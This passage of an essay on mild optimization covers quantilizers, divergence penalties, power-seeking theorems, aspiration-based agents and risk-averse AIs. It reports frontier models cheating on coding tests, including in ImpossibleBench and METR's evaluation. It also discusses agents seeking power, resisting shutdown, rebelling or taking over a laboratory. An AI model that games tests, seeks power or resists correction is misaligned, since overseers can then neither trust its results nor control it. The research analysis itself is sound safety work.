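| Cap on every answer (100 times) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
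| χ² divergence (49) | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 140,000 |
| KL divergence (3.6 nats) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 7 |

The χ² limit is stricter than the KL limit but still much looser than the quantilizer's cap.

The penalty usually compares the actions that policies choose in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also changed this, comparing how much time each policy spends in each situation, much as Kosoy did for quantilizers. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to people with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the program gives slightly less each time, each action is almost the same as the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels go far outside the healthy range.

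They trained policies on a proxy in several simulated tasks and measured the true reward, where higher numbers are better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
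| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic task and none in the insulin task. The new χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every task. For chatbot answers, comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by the time they spend in each state, and the difference between the χ² and KL results, 0.13, is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. The case for χ² is therefore weakest for chatbots, the systems that most people use. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on time spent in each state did better than χ².

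The figures also overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers report each one at its best strength, which they found by looking at the true reward. Designers without access to V would have to choose the strength some other way, though the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice of what to compare to matter more for language models that act over many steps and use tools.

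### Models that cheat on tests

Language models now write and run programs over many steps. The programmer wants software that works (V), but the proxy is often the score on a set of automatic tests (U). *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models raise that score without doing the work. Its coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

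The limits in this section cannot easily prevent this. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's attempts at an impossible task involve cheating. A program that collects 100 attempts and keeps one that passes will keep a cheat 63 percent of the time. As with the noodles in peanut sauce, the cap gives little protection against something the base model already does fairly often.

By 2026 cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated:

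| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to R&D World, METR also wrote that it detected a higher cheating rate than for any public model it had evaluated.

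These results support the claim about unforeseen maxima. The test writers meant to reward working software, but capable models found options that score as well or better and are worth much less. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models cheated more, as Arbital's schema predicts when an agent searches a larger set of options. There may be other explanations, such as differences in how companies train their strongest models. "Unforeseen" is also only partly right now, since researchers who build a test to catch cheating expect to find some.

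The results are much less informative about edge instantiation. A program that passes a test without solving the problem is a shortcut, and it is hard to name a neglected quantity that the model has pushed to its limit. Some other cases in this section fit Russell's observation better. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars learned to block the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, but drivers on the ramps could wait indefinitely because the proxy left out their waiting time. The silent teacher also reached an extreme, with replies of zero length.

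These are single examples, and researchers tend to publish the striking ones. To test Arbital's claim about most goals, someone would have to collect many objectives written in good faith, find the highest-scoring option for each, and count how many of them are extreme.

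## Other designs that do not maximize, 2021 to 2026

Quantilizers, KL penalties and early stopping all keep an agent away from the top of its ranking of outcomes. In 2021 Alex Turner argued that this might not be enough, because an agent can bring about most outcomes only if it first stays switched on, keeps its options open and gathers resources, which he calls seeking power. An agent that aims for a lower-ranked outcome will therefore probably seek power too. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published the proofs the following year in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

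### Counting outcomes

Their example is a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player runs through a maze and avoids ghosts. Going left leads straight to a ghost and death. Going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function gives the three outcomes scores of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to hand out these scores, and death comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. The chance that the agent survives is then:

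| How the agent chooses | Death scores 10 | Death scores 5 | Death scores 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random among scores of at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.5-quantilizer, all outcomes equally likely under γ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row because each rule depends only on the scores, not on whether an outcome is death or fruit. Over all six ways of assigning the scores, the agent chooses each outcome equally often. If there were a thousand outcomes beyond the ghost, the agent would choose death one time in 1,001 on average, whether it maximized or satisficed.

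Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general version. They take any utility function, reassign its scores among outcomes in every possible way, and count the variants under which the agent is more likely to choose from one set of outcomes than from another. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, the variants that favor the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller by at least n to one. A copy is a set of options that becomes identical to the smaller set when two outcomes swap labels.

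Having more options isn't enough by itself. Suppose one door leads to a guaranteed cherry and the other offers two gambles, neither of which is a copy of that outcome. One gamble gives a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of a banana, and the other reverses those odds. If the three fruits are scored 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer takes the cherry in four of the six possible assignments of scores, although the other door has twice as many options.

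Turner concluded that no scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency, however it combines the scores. A member of SatisfIA, a project on agents that don't maximize, objected that he could see no formal proof of this and suspected that it assumed agents choose at random. The 2022 paper does prove it, in an appendix, without that assumption. The proof requires that the agent's choice depend only on the options' expected utilities, and that the copies exist. The objector was right, though, that the result does not cover an agent that also uses other criteria.

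The same condition limits how far the result applies to quantilizers. Turner and Tadepalli cover only quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, where every option starts out equally likely. A base distribution drawn from human behavior adds information that the scores do not contain, and the quantilizer's cap on the probability of rare power-seeking plans then holds under every possible utility function. Turner conjectured that the tendency to seek power returns when the base distribution gives enough probability to outcomes that require power.

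He also raised a practical problem that I think matters more. Most ordinary plans achieve nothing impressive, so users may rerun the agent until it produces one that does. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 cures a disease safely and one in 10,000 cures it by taking over a laboratory. A user who keeps sampling plans until one cures the disease will get the takeover one time in 11. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among the plans that accomplish something, which is a stricter requirement than being safe on average.

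### What "most goals" means

The theorem counts every rearrangement of a utility function as one variant, including those that make dying Pac-Man's best outcome. People write goals that depend on a few features of the world rather than shuffling scores at random, and little can be inferred about any particular goal from a count of variants. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

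Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines several results of this kind, including theirs, and argues that they don't establish the kind of tendency that the argument for existential risk needs. In the discussion of Turner's later post about their paper, one reader called the result impressive but found the conclusion weaker than he wanted. Another showed that statements of the form "most variants favor B over A" can go in a circle, so that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Such statements therefore can't always rank what agents tend to want, though the same reader thought the paper's main results would survive a stricter definition.

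The tendency also depends on ability. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, the player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. Most ways of scoring the final screen therefore favor leaving. But the learning algorithm DQN never learned to get out, so no reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli think that today's agents are harmless in this respect because they can't carry out the necessary plans, and that better training methods will remove this protection.

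The counting argument mainly undermines mild-optimization designs that limit how high an agent aims but do not otherwise restrict its plans. A satisficer's goal of 100 paperclips already permits extreme plans, and the argument gives a reason to expect that many of the permitted plans involve gaining power.

### Choosing q by the quality of the proxy

Jeremy Gillen kept the quantilizer but wanted a better way to set how strongly it optimizes, because he thought designers would know neither the average hidden cost nor how much cost to accept. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) gives a four-step method for deriving the degree of optimization from how well a learned model of human values predicts cases it has not seen, which engineers can measure.

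1. Engineers train a model that gives, for each plan, a probability to each value the plan might truly have.
2. They test it on ordinary plans that it did not train on, and calculate its average surprise, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true value. A statistical margin turns the test result into an upper limit, B.
3. The agent moves from the base distribution to the top fraction q. By the same reasoning as Taylor's limit on hidden costs, the average surprise can then rise to at most B/q.
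4. The agent considers every way of assigning true values that respects this limit, and picks the distribution over plans that does best in the worst case.

(This is the version for values that come in steps, such as marks out of ten. Gillen uses a continuous scale, which adds a constant to the formula.)

Suppose the model gives each plan a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless. A worthless plan then causes a surprise of 6.9. If B is 0.5 and the agent quantilizes at q = 0.5, the average surprise can be at most 1, so at most 14 percent of the plans it chooses can be worthless. At q = 0.1, the average surprise can reach 5, and up to 72 percent of the chosen plans could be worthless. If engineers improve the model until B is 0.05, the limit on worthless plans at q = 0.1 falls to 7 percent, so a better proxy lets the agent optimize harder.

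Gillen tested the rule on artificial examples. He made up the value model and the limit B, which he set at more than ten times the model's actual average loss. He based that margin on published theory for a program that recognizes handwritten digits, which limited the error to about 16 percent when the measured error was 1.8 percent. The best distribution was often exactly a quantilizer, but sometimes it also left out the plans at the very top.

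An ordinary quantilizer always keeps the top plan, but Gillen's rule can drop it when the model is unsure about it. If the model gives the highest-ranked plan a 1 in 10 chance of being worthless, that outcome has a surprise of only 2.3 units, so the worst case will make that plan worthless before it changes the others. A high but uncertain score therefore counts as a warning, which is roughly in line with the argument about edge instantiation.

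The examples show what the rule prescribes but can't show whether a real value model would have a trustworthy B. A test on ordinary plans can miss a rare disaster, as the foundry's records could.

One reader of the post pointed out that nearly every method of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best answer to some worst-case problem, so the question is which worst case the designers want to guard against. Another shared Demski and Garrabrant's worry about users who keep lowering q. Gillen hoped that users would be less tempted to change a setting derived from theory than one picked by hand, which seems optimistic when money is at stake.

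The hardest objection was that a policy made of individually likely actions may be very unlikely as a whole, as in the problem of the ten days of painkillers. Gillen suggested that the agent could split policies into nearly independent parts. The commenter doubted that many such divisions exist. Gillen agreed that this might be hard, hoped to prove that an approximate division changes q only slightly, and said that he had not yet worked on it. As a fallback, he proposed drawing whole policies from an approximate distribution and discarding some to correct the errors.

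Another comment bears on the dispute over whether quantilizers would build quantilizers. According to it, Alex Appel had shown that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, and the work would soon be public.

A team that included Gillen then asked when an agent should do anything other than maximize. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, accept that an agent with correct beliefs about the true value should maximize expected value, because those beliefs would already account for some plans being overrated. In one of their simulated examples, the size of the proxy's error differed from plan to plan, so plans with moderate proxy scores were worth more on average than plans with very high ones. An agent that knew this would avoid the very high-scoring plans by itself.

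No agent has exactly correct beliefs. An agent that maximizes over approximate beliefs is maximizing another proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. The team considered limited optimization for this reason, but left experiments comparing it with ordinary maximizing for later. The team also notes that a standard way of training neural networks, gradient descent with a fixed step size, already behaves like a limited optimizer, because its random steps keep it moving around the best solution without settling on it.

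### Goals with an upper end

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues on the SatisfIA project want to drop the maximized score. Their agents receive an "aspiration", a target for some quantity, such as making the expected number of apples equal to 3 or keeping it between 2 and 4. A warehouse full of apples would meet the goal of a satisficer told to get at least 3, but an agent with either of these aspirations would have missed its target.

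The designers assume that the agent has a good model of its world and that engineers write its decision procedure by hand instead of letting training produce it. This rules out an agent that consists of one large neural network, as most current systems do.

1. Working backward from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected total that it could still reach from each state, and from each action in that state.
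2. It picks an action whose range contains the target. If it prefers, it can pick two actions, one aimed at or below the target and one at or above it, and choose between them at random so that the average comes out right.
3. When it sees where the action has led, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the new state's range.

In the project's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there in time two times out of three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport, and is zero if it stays at home.

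Suppose the target is 3 and the agent takes public transport. The target is halfway between 2 and 4, the range of expected totals for that choice. If the agent reaches the market, the range there is 3 to 6, so its new target is the midpoint, 4.5, and it buys one pack or two with equal probability. If it arrives too late, the total is zero. The expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as required. If the agent instead has an acceptable range of 2 to 4, it can convert both ends in the same way, giving 3 to 6 at the market, where any purchase will do.

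Heitzig and colleagues proved that this always works if the world model is correct, the starting target is achievable, and the task has finitely many states and never revisits any of them. The agent calculates its ranges state by state, so it doesn't have to compare all possible policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

The proof is about averages, though. The agent on public transport comes home with zero, three or six apples, each with probability one third, which averages three. Someone who asks for three apples would rather the agent walked and bought one pack, which gives exactly three. The designers give a more alarming example, in which an agent with a target for the earth's average temperature could meet it by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

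An aspiration leaves the agent a large set of acceptable policies, whereas a maximization goal usually leaves one or very few. The design therefore needs further criteria so that the agent can pick a safe policy from that set. Candidate criteria include how much a plan changes the world, how novel it is, how random the agent's behavior is, and how much power to alter the world the plan would give the agent.

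Heitzig's group would rather choose among acceptable plans by safety criteria than pick one at random, because dangerous plans may be too common for random choice to avoid them. Turner has the same worry, and his theorem does not cover an agent that measures its own power and avoids gaining more. But a measure of power is also a proxy, and the agent could find a strange plan that scores well on it, just as a low-impact agent might. Even the obvious criterion of low variance would bring back the widget factory that takes control of its supply chain to keep production steady. Much therefore depends on how hard the agent searches for the safest plan. When the group described these criteria, it was still investigating several measures of power, some of which were too slow to calculate exactly.

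### A modest goal that gets in people's way

A reader of the project's introduction thought it had identified the wrong problem. He argued that an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still end up in a deadly conflict with humanity, because people who learn of its goal will try to shut it down, and the surest way to get the paperclips made is to remove their ability to interfere. He regarded quantilizers as a dead end for the same reason.

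The project replied that its method might be a necessary part of a safe system but was never meant to be the whole system. In this view, a system should refuse a task that would foreseeably conflict with other people's goals, and a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. The jury would reject almost every goal to do something "as much as possible", so people would need a safe way to pursue the remaining, limited goals.

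I think the design can answer part of the objection better than this. An agent that must succeed with a probability of exactly 95 percent would miss its target if it removed people to reach 99.99 percent. But this works only if ordinary means can reach 95 percent. If people are determined to stop the agent from making paperclips, it can meet the target only by overcoming them, so a modest target doesn't protect them.

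### An agent that prefers a sure payment

Forethought's proposal keeps maximization but changes what the agent maximizes. Developers would train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. Such an AI should prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of controlling everything.

Suppose an AI's utility from w units of resources is w/(w + 1). A payment of 9 units is worth 0.9, and control of the world, which provides a billion units, is worth almost exactly 1. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, rebelling is worth about as much as its chance of success. The AI therefore accepts the payment unless it is more than 90 percent sure of winning. A risk-neutral AI would rebel even if its chance of winning were one in 100 million.

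The people who made the proposal accept the limit that this calculation suggests. They expect it to fail for AIs that could rebel with near-certain success, and to work for earlier ones that might lose. One reader objected that this would remove the warning shots, since the first AI to rebel would be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI could be paid to reveal evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion.

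Another reader hoped that risk aversion would also stop an AI that had finished its task from using up the world's resources to make sure it had measured the result correctly. This seems too hopeful, since the broomstick kept fetching water despite diminishing returns.

Risk aversion and quantilizing protect against different things. A risk-averse agent is an expected-utility maximizer that weighs the chance of success, while a quantilizer relies on dangerous actions being rare under γ. The authors consider training a quantilizer an open problem. A developer can at least reward an AI for choosing sure payments over gambles, though the AI might learn to do so only at the stakes used in training.

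### Raising money for a roof

An invented example shows how the designs differ. A town library asks an agent to raise $100,000 for a new roof. The base distribution γ comes from human fundraisers. One option is a theft that would bring in $10 million but has only a 10 percent chance of success.

| Plan | Probability under γ | Expected money (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send letters | 0.600 | 60 | 60 |
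| Hold a concert | 0.300 | 100 | 100 |
| Pressure donors by telephone | 0.099 | 150 | 90 |
| Steal from the town's bank accounts | 0.001 | 1,000 | −3,000 |

A satisficer that picks at random among the plans expected to raise at least 100 steals a third of the time. Turner's argument is about rules like this, which depend only on the scores.

Suppose, as in Gillen's approach, that the designers know only that U overstates V by at most 10 on average when people choose the plan. With this simpler kind of information, the best rule is always a quantilizer. Here the best q is 0.4, which guarantees an average V of about 90. If the average error were at most 2, the best q would be 0.1.

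An agent with an aspiration of exactly 100 could hold the concert. It could also send letters 96 percent of the time and steal 4 percent of the time, which has the same expected total. If it also has a criterion to avoid gaining power or breaking into computers, it chooses the concert.

If the risk-averse agent's utility from raising m is m/(m + 100), the concert is worth 0.5, the telephone campaign 0.6 and the theft 0.1, so the agent chooses the telephone campaign and pressures the donors.

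| Design | Choice | Chance of theft | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer choosing at random | Concert, telephone or theft | 33% | −937 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.4 | Usually the concert | 0.25% | 90 |
| Aspiration of 100 with a safety criterion | Concert | 0 | 100 |
| Risk-averse maximizer | Telephone | 0 | 90 |

The aspiration-based agent does best because somebody has given it a suitable target and a criterion that recognizes theft, which the other designs lack. The ranking of the designs also depends on the theft's chance of success. If that chance were 70 percent, the theft's utility for the risk-averse agent would rise to 0.69 and the agent would steal. The 0.4-quantilizer would still steal only once in 400 times, because the theft already ranked first and would be no more common among human fundraisers.
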